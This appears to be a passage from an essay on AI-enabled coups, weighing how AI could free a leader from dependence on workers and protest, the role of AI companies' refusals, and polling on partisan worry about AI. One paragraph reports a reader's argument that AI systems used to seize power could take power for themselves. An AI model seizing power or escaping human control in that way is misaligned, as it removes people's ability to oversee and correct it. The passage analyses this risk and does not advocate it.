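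A few workers could still have a lot of power. The people who run electricity grids, maintain data centers or repair drones could do far more than 5 percent of the damage in the example, at least until machines replace them too. A leader would presumably watch them closely and pay them well.

AI could weaken elections even though voting doesn't depend on anyone's labor. A leader who loses an election leaves office only if he respects the rules or expects trouble if he stays. In Fearon's model, that trouble is mass protest. If AI protects the leader from protest, voters can't force him to leave after he loses.

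AI companies may become the group whose refusal matters most. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can refuse a government. In a Morning Consult poll, 53 percent of respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, and only 29 percent thought they should have to give the military full access. But a leader can threaten a handful of companies much more easily than 100,000 officials, and he needs only one good supplier to agree. Support for the companies also depends partly on party, which makes it easier for a popular leader to punish them.

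In a reply to *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems to take power for themselves. The leader would have to rely on the systems to seize power, and he couldn't easily use people to control them at the same time. If that is right, his own supporters have a reason to object that has nothing to do with the opposing party, since they might end up ruled by AI systems instead of by either party.

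### Would shared worry about AI unite the parties?

Worry about AI crosses party lines more than most political subjects do. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 Americans in late September, in which 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the parties hardly differed on this. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither.

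These attitudes are the best reason to doubt that a president's supporters would back him in an AI-enabled power grab. They might recognize a danger in AI that they would excuse in an executive order. It is unclear whether they would still see that danger after their leader told them the AI was safe.

Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is a partial test. Ortutay and Sanders report that most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, and that 67 percent of all adults disapproved of his handling of it. So a president can endorse rapid AI development without convincing most of his own party. But the parties may be moving apart. In a poll around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In late September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. The two organizations use different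 samples and wording, which could account for much of the increase.

Republican politicians have not simply followed their leaders on AI either. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to attach a measure blocking state AI laws to must-pass bills, although their party controlled both houses. Trump then signed an executive order telling his officials to draft a national policy that would burden AI companies as little as possible. The legislators' independence is encouraging, but it did not stop the president from continuing without them.

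Partisan trust in the government to regulate AI has already shifted with the presidency. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* reports that in November 2025 Pew Research Center found for the first time that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life, though they disagreed about whether to trust the United States to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, a reversal from earlier surveys. The most likely reason is that a Republican now runs the government. People can be as worried about AI as their opponents are and still be comfortable with their own president controlling it.

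A leader wouldn't have to persuade his supporters that AI is harmless, because he could agree that it is dangerous and say that this is why he must control it. A president who took over the leading AI companies and gave himself the final say over their systems could truthfully tell voters that he was keeping AI under human control.
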